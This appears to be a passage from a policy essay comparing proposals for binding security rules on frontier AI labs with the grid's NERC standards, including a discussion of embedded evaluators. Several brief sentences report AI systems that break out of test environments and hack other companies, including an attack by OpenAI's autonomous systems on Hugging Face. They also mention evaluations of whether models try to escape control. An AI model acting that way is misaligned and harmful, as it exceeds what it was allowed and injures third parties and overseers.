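The study rates SAFE-AI highest for security and likelihood of compliance, but also expects it to burden the industry most. These ratings are judgments about programs that don't exist, and the security rating is hard to reconcile with the programs' details. The mandatory program, SAFE-AI, aims for roughly levels 3 and 4 on RAND's scale, while the voluntary one, SecureAI, would require the equivalent of level 5 from the few labs whose models handle secret government data.

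Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry consortium could enforce much, because they think industry-led regimes, including the payment card security standard, still depend on government powers. That seems wrong about payment cards, since card networks enforce the standard through contracts and a shop that can't take cards loses customers. AI labs depend on cloud companies and chip suppliers, which could in principle demand good security in the same way, though some of those suppliers also own stakes in labs or compete with them.

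### How SAFE-AI would work

RAND's SAFE-AI and the SAFE AI Act are separate proposals. SAFE-AI ("Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI") is a hypothetical program in a 2025 study that concerns the theft, misuse and compromise of models. The SAFE AI Act is a 2026 draft bill with a much wider scope.

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would give regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with the labs. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to make major decisions and set the thresholds for three tiers. Mitch and colleagues offer these as examples:

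| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Defend against foreign governments; undergo regular audits and government penetration tests; report continuously |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Meet baseline standards; undergo yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Register models; meet baseline standards; certify its own compliance |

A lab would first register its models and report the computing power used to train them, and the regulator would assign the lab a tier. A lab in either of the upper two tiers might have to examine its weaknesses, including those involving staff and suppliers, and write a security plan for the regulator to approve. Inspectors would visit, interview people from engineers to executives, and compare the plan with what the lab did.

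The baseline standards would be prescriptive, while the additional standards for Tier 1 would be outcome-based, such as "Prevent sophisticated nation-state actors from gaining unauthorized access to" model weights. Although the study presents evidence against self-attestation, SAFE-AI would let Tier 3 labs certify themselves and would have every lab report the number that decides its tier.

In a penetration test, friendly hackers try to break in to find weaknesses. The testers would come from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already do this for some organizations for free. These tests would come much closer to measuring security than a grid audit does, because the result doesn't depend on the paperwork. But the government's teams are short of staff, and those at CISA lost people in early 2025. Labs may also be reluctant to let government hackers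 near their most valuable secrets. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the lab's defenders watch the testers work.

Labs would have to report a serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also submit a quarterly summary of attempted intrusions, with figures such as how quickly they detect and respond to attacks. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

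A lab that failed an audit would usually get a deadline first, for example 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days for a moderate one. Fines would follow if it missed the deadline:

| Violation | Example | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Reporting an incident late | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeatedly failing to put core protections in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Willful negligence | At least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

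Mitch and colleagues would cap total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the cap would be $200 million, which daily fines for a critical violation would reach after 38 days. A 2% cap would have allowed a fine of about $490 million against Duke Energy, which paid $10 million.

The cap works badly for a young lab that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue. If its revenue were $50 million, it could be willfully negligent with very dangerous weights and owe at most $1 million. For such a lab, the regulator would need its other main power, to halt the training or release of frontier models until the lab fixes the problem. A company racing its rivals would probably fear a halt more than a fine. The regulator could also publish the names of labs that failed to comply, which NERC refuses to do for CIP violations.

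### The computing threshold

SAFE-AI's tiers use computing power as a stand-in for how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters is the number of weights in the model and tokens is the number of pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it in Tier 2. With 42 trillion tokens it takes slightly more than 10²⁶ and moves to Tier 1. Nobody would think that the extra 5% of text made it much more worth stealing.

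Any threshold has hard cases near the line. A bigger problem with a compute threshold is that a model's abilities also depend on how well the lab trains it, so a lab with better methods or data might build a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

If the tiers applied to individual models, such a model would be in Tier 2, and its developer would not have to defend it against foreign governments or let government testers attack it. But Mitch and colleagues mostly describe assigning labs to tiers, in which case a single training run above 10²⁶ would put a whole lab in Tier 1. Even then, an efficient lab that kept every run at 9 × 10²⁵ would stay in Tier 2, however capable its models were.

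California's law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, used it too, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That version covered any company that had trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. This avoided the model-by-model problem, but the bill would still have missed an efficient lab that never crossed the threshold.

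The line also becomes less useful over time as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years, and would drop below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ when

*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

SAFE-AI's board could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the rules would then also cover large models that are inefficient and not very capable. Measuring capability directly would be more accurate, but testers need a trained model, and a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Coverage could also depend on spending. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte praised the July bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development, which would tend to cover a rich lab however efficient its training was. A security law could use several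 measures and cover any lab that met one of them.

The grid's 1,500-megawatt threshold has a similar weakness.

### The bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

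Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. It required all frontier developers to report on each new model and on critical safety incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill's other requirements increased with the size of the company. A large developer needed third-party certification that it followed a framework it had chosen. A very large one needed a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body, to judge whether its practices were adequate.

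The July bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one a lab used only internally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. Trahan's revised bill drops that restriction on stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on.

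The main argument for private verifiers is speed. In a paper on an earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The grid's experience gives some support for delegating inspections, but NERC's regional entities all audit against the same standards. A verifier judging each lab's own framework would have a harder job, and two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same practice.

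Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to require them. A release license does little by itself to prevent theft, because a lab may hold the finished weights for months before it applies.

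The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

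Sponsors defend these bills mostly by citing what models might do, and much less by citing the risk that someone might steal them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced the SAFE AI Act's outline, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and promised civil penalties for violations, but did not mention stolen weights. A regulator might still use a general power over AI safety to require a particular level of security, much as FERC's power over reliability came to cover cybersecurity.

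### What the labs propose for themselves

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and outside auditors to examine large developers every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out two weaknesses. First, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Second, the auditors would check each lab against a framework the lab had written itself.

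Khan also doubts that the industry needs a new market of private assessors. There are only about five frontier labs, so government staff might assess them faster and more independently. Khan warns that "critical safety incident" is hard to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later nobody has settled which incidents companies must report. Grid companies similarly complain that attempted intrusions are hard to define.

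Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. But in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it already was.

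Some campaigners want AI companies to have no part in writing the rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". NERC's practice of letting industry draft the standards would probably not satisfy them.

### Which proposals resemble NERC?

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Main sanction | Like NERC? |
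| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC CIP, for comparison | Industry, with FERC's approval | NERC and regional entities | Fines | – |
| RAND's SAFE-AI | Federal regulator | Federal regulator, with NSA or CISA testers | Fines; halting training or release | Only in being mandatory |
| RAND's SecureAI | Federal procurement officials | Accredited private assessors | Loss of federal work | No |
| RAND's FASSO | Industry consortium | Private auditors | Loss of certificate; publicity | Only in who drafts |
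| RAND's collaboration option | Each lab, with voluntary federal standards | Nobody has to | None | Like NERC before 2005 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Government can block a model | Partly, in who inspects |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator sets up the evaluations | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Partly, in who inspects |
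| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal regulator | Government evaluators inside labs | Civil penalties; blocking release; liability | Only in being mandatory |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, with each lab writing its own framework | CAISI and private auditors | Liability for severe harm | Partly, in who inspects |

No proposal in the table combines industry drafting, federal approval and legal force, as the grid's system does. This is a little surprising in RAND's case, because Mitch and colleagues describe NERC as a hybrid of industry and government, but each of their three compliance regimes for AI puts one or the other in charge. A version of NERC for AI labs would need FASSO's drafting committees, a law that bound every frontier lab to the committees' standards, and an agency that could reject a weak standard.

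Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body for AI. Such a body would resemble NERC more closely if labs had to join and a federal agency had to approve its standards before they took effect. If labs could leave whenever a standard became expensive, the body would have the same weakness as the council that utilities founded in 1968.

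## Whether the grid precedent supports binding rules for AI labs

No current proposal copies NERC, but supporters of binding security rules for AI labs can still argue from the grid's experience. They need four premises:

1. Companies spend too little on security because other people bear much of the loss from a break-in.
2. Voluntary commitments do not correct this.
3. Binding rules with audits raise companies' actual security, not just their compliance.
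4. Frontier labs resemble grid companies in the respects that matter.

If all four are true, binding rules would make the labs more secure, though the rules could still cost more than they are worth.

### Who bears the loss

A company that considers only its own money will buy a safeguard if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* + *F*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of a break-in without it and with it, *L* is what a break-in would cost the company, and *F* is the penalty the company can expect each year if it goes without. Society as a whole gains from the safeguard if

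*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*L* + *X*)

where *X* is the loss to everyone else. When *X* is large and *F* is small, the company will turn down safeguards that society would want it to buy.

Suppose a lab has a 4% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and a safeguard would cut that to 1%. A theft would cost the lab $500 million and everyone else $10 billion. (These figures are invented.) The table shows the results if the safeguard costs $20 million a year and if it costs $150 million.

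| | Cheap safeguard | Expensive safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $20 million | $150 million |
| Yearly benefit to the lab | $15 million | $15 million |
| Yearly benefit to society, including the lab | $315 million | $315 million |
| Yearly fine needed, if audits catch half of violators | Over $10 million | Over $270 million |

Without a fine, the lab buys neither, although both are worth the money to society.

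*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2015) calculates how much more a company should spend on security once it counts other people's losses. In its model, each extra dollar of security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. For the broad families of curves it studies relating spending to breach risk, a company acting for itself should spend at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no extra security. Counting other people's losses raises that limit by at most 37% of those people's expected losses.

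In the example, the lab's own expected loss is 4% of $500 million, or $20 million, so it should spend no more than about $7 million if it counts only its own losses. Including everyone else's expected loss of $400 million raises the limit to about $155 million. The lab's own limit is below the $15 million in the table because a company in the model can adjust its spending in small steps, while the safeguard in the table is all or nothing. The economics therefore supports making labs spend much more, but not an unlimited amount.

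*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) likewise concludes that companies can rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because some of the losses fall on others. The premise is therefore well supported in theory. How much it matters for AI depends on *X*, which nobody knows, whereas the 2003 blackout had provided a rough figure for the grid. In the example, the cheap safeguard is worth buying if a theft would cost outsiders more than about $167 million, but the expensive one is worth buying only if it would cost them more than $4.5 billion. Someone who doubts that a thief could do much harm with a model can accept this reasoning and still oppose expensive rules.

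A further objection is that a safeguard at one lab may just send the thief to another, so society gains less than the formula implies. That is a reason to set a common minimum for all labs, because a thief who wants a frontier model needs to steal only one. If five labs each have an independent 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 5%. If one of them has a 10% chance, the total rises to over 13%. The grid has a similar problem, since one careless company can put the others' customers at risk.

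### Trade secrets and promises

Labs already have a strong reason to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable trade secrets, while a utility's control settings are worth little to a competitor. If a theft would cost the lab in the example $5 billion instead of $500 million, the cheap safeguard would be worth $150 million a year to the lab, which would buy it without a law.

How much a lab loses when its model is stolen depends on who steals it. A rival that sells a copy takes the lab's customers. If a foreign intelligence service secretly uses the model for hacking, the lab may lose almost nothing and may never find out. The desire to protect trade secrets therefore gives labs the least reason to guard against some of the thieves who could do the most harm to others. It also gives little reason for caution to a lab that plans to publish its weights.

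The labs' published frameworks are meant to fill this gap. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various security standards, and that the labs differed in how they measured a model's capabilities, when they would tighten security and which controls they would add. Former employees of frontier labs have described a lax attitude to safety and security, which they attributed to a desire not to slow progress. Voluntary action also depends on companies believing in the danger, and in 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called concerns about it "preposterously ridiculous".

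Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, the accord has no more legal force than NERC's standards had before 2005.

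The grid's history gives the premise some support, because some companies did not fully follow NERC's voluntary standards. But the best evidence of this concerns matters such as tree trimming. The voluntary cyber standards lasted less than five years before binding ones replaced them, and nobody measured how well companies followed them. For AI labs, the premise is most convincing when the thief is a government and least convincing when it is a competitor.

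### How much audited rules can achieve

The studies of the grid support only a modest version of the third premise. The CIP standards probably made large control centers harder to break into, but nobody has measured by how much.

Supporters of AI rules usually want more than the basic protections that the CIP standards require. A frontier lab probably already has firewalls and multi-factor authentication, so a rule at that level would mostly help a lab that had fallen behind the others. That would be useful if a thief needs to steal only one lab's model. But the grid provides no evidence that audits can make a company that already keeps out criminals able to keep out a leading foreign intelligence service.

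Rules could even weaken security at a good lab if they took its security staff away from their work to collect evidence of compliance, as some grid companies say happens to them. A regime built around penetration tests, like those in RAND's SAFE-AI proposal, might avoid this problem. But the CIP standards don't include penetration tests by the regulator, so supporters couldn't cite the grid as proof that such a regime works.

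### How labs differ from utilities

**Cost.** A regulated utility can recover prudent compliance spending from its customers, so *c* is close to zero for its shareholders. A lab has to pay out of its revenue or its investors' money. It could raise prices if all its rivals had the same costs, but customers might then switch to a foreign model or one they can download and run themselves. Rules would therefore burden labs more than regulated utilities, but they would still be workable, since power plants that sell at market prices follow the CIP standards without guaranteed recovery. The government could also pay part of the cost, for example by testing labs' defenses for free.

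**Unfinished standards.** FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It concludes that the standards were not designed for this purpose, which leaves labs to treat their sites as ordinary data centers or to improvise. Some of the gaps are:

- Ordinary defenses concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data move between the chips, and monitoring tools may not be able to keep up.
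- During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, but existing standards do not cover them well enough.
- An intruder who reaches the systems that manage the machines and their built-in software may be able to spread across the whole cluster.
- There is no shared vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a training run.

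The contrast with the grid is real but easy to exaggerate. Utilities had decades of experience with reliability rules when the CIP standards became binding, but only a few years with a common cyber standard. FAI also considers many existing controls directly applicable to AI sites. It recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set and adding AI-specific supplements. Congress could make the settled parts binding first and leave the rest voluntary until labs know what works.

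CIP-015 took about five years and nine months from FERC's order to the first compliance date, long enough for a lab that released a new frontier model every six months to release eleven. Even CIP-014, a much quicker standard, took long enough for three. But security rules mostly concern buildings, networks and people, which change less quickly than models do. A rule that limits who can copy a model's weights would still apply when the lab released its next model. Rules tied to particular attack methods would become outdated much faster, especially if attackers use AI to find new methods.

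Grid companies, like AI labs, face foreign intelligence services, as the Volt Typhoon intrusion showed. The bigger difference is that a utility can recover from a successful attack, as Ukraine's did when they restored power within hours, while a lab can't undo the theft of its weights. Recovery plans, an important part of the CIP standards, are therefore much less useful to a lab. Detection still helps if it is fast enough to interrupt the copying. Ordinary baseline controls would make an intelligence service work harder, but would probably not stop one that had made a particular lab's weights a top priority.

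**Foreign rivals.** AI labs have foreign competitors, whereas a utility in Ohio doesn't compete with one in China. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow US labs and give an advantage to foreign developers that don't have to meet them. The usual reply is that theft gives away a lead even faster. Both points can be right, and which matters more depends on how likely theft is. Suppose a lab is 26 weeks ahead of its foreign rivals, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and a security rule would delay the lab by three weeks. On average, the rule would preserve more of the lead than the delay takes away only if it reduced the chance of theft by more than 3 ÷ 26, or about 12 percentage points. The safeguard in the earlier example reduces it by three points, so it would fail this test, although the harm it prevents to everyone else might still justify it. A rule that caused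 no delay would pass if it reduced the chance of theft at all.

In the example, a fine as large as Duke Energy's $10 million would be about enough to make a lab buy the cheap safeguard, but getting it to buy the expensive one would take fines of over $270 million a year. Under the 2% cap suggested for SAFE-AI, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would owe at most $200 million, so it would save money by paying the fine instead of buying the expensive safeguard. Halting a release would be much more effective. If a lab expects $6 billion from a new model in its first year, a month's delay costs it roughly $500 million in sales.

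Congress could also make labs pay for the damage that follows a theft. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) studies a software vendor whose customers can also protect themselves. If the vendor is liable for all damage, it spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Combining a minimum standard with partial liability can correct this. The result may not fully apply to AI, because most victims of a stolen model could not have protected themselves, and a lab couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the lab was worth. Both differences make a minimum standard more important.

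### Few firms, close inspection

Some of the differences favor AI rules. The CIP standards bind well over a thousand companies, but there are only about five frontier labs. A staff of 60 investigators, far too few for the health regulator, would provide 12 for each lab. Inspectors could learn how one lab's systems work and judge its security plan on its merits, so the rules would need less of the detail that small utilities want and large ones resent. But inspectors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way, or hope to work there. Having so few labs also makes it even harder than on the grid to find out statistically which rules work.

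In late 2026, two labs began to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show that information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

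In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The program that followed in November is narrower than that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Two of them have described short pilots with defined subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one.

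| | Grid auditors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | Federal law | Agreement with the lab | Agreement with the lab |
| Access | Records, samples and interviews, after months of notice | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed subjects |
| Main subject | Compliance with written standards | Risks from the lab's models | Whether models try to escape control |
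| What the public learns | Almost nothing about CIP violations | Conclusions, with redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Penalty for a bad result | Possible fine | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

Resident evaluators can see things that periodic auditors can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Checks at release can also come too late to stop theft, because a thief can take a checkpoint months earlier. A resident could also notice staff ignoring a security rule, whereas a grid company has nine months to put its records in order before an audit.

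The early results show that what the public learns from an outside assessment depends heavily on its terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, but they still learn more than NERC tells the public about CIP violations.

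The terms at OpenAI are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

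Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The shortfall is some of the best recent evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough. OpenAI made a clear promise under public pressure, delivered a smaller version two months later, and faced no legal consequence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. The objection about authority is hard to answer, although METR can still exert some influence by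 publishing.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, so money may not be scarce, but a lab is still choosing its own examiner. A law could fix much of this by giving evaluators a right of access and an independent source of money. The grid's arrangement is better because customers fund the regional entities through a charge that the audited company can't withhold.

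These evaluators mostly study how models behave, not whether someone could steal them. A security inspector would need different skills and would also be a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Every inspector with deep access gives attackers another possible way in, which is a good reason to require inspectors to work on the lab's premises and equipment.

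### The best case for binding rules

A sensible, modest first law would require every frontier lab to adopt the controls that experts already agree on, protect checkpoints as carefully as finished models, and report any theft of weights. Government testers would try to break in, and the regulator could delay a release if a lab failed to fix the weaknesses they found. This would need only a small staff because there are so few labs. Waiting for perfect standards would leave the weakest lab unprotected, and FERC's decision to approve flawed standards and order improvements shows that a regulator doesn't have to wait.

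The case for binding rules assumes that audited rules improve actual security. The grid's experience supports this for basic protections, so the case for a common minimum standard is fairly good. The case for a law meant to keep out the most capable governments is much weaker, because it would depend on tests and controls without a comparable track record.

### The best case for voluntary standards

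Supporters of voluntary standards can accept that a theft would harm outsiders, but they have to reject the premise that voluntary commitments don't correct the problem. They can point out that labs have valuable secrets to protect, more expertise than any regulator and plenty of money. Labs have also let evaluators in without a law requiring it. Binding rules written now could lock in immature practices and favor large companies over new ones that can't afford a compliance department. Meanwhile, the government could help labs that ask for it, as in RAND's collaboration option.

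The grid relied on voluntary standards for decades and moved to mandatory ones only after the 2003 blackout. But a blackout is impossible to hide, while a lab could keep a theft of model weights secret or never notice it. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence that voluntary standards are failing should therefore at least support a duty to report thefts, because without one that evidence may never appear.

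### The best case for licensing

A supporter of licensing can agree that labs underinvest and that promises are not enough, but still argue that labs are more like nuclear plants than grid companies. In both cases there are few of them, and an accident or theft could do great and irreversible harm to outsiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plant operators and requires them to have safeguards. Under a similar system, a lab would have to show that its security was adequate before it trained a model above some threshold of risk.

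Licensing solves the problem of weak fines, because a lab that can't train its next model loses far more than $200 million. It also puts the burden of proof on the lab. But the regulator would have to decide what counts as adequate before the standards are finished, and might approve everything or delay everything. Each week of review would also reduce the lab's lead over foreign rivals. And supporters have no better evidence for licensing than for the grid's rules, so they have to argue from how bad a theft could be, which nobody knows.
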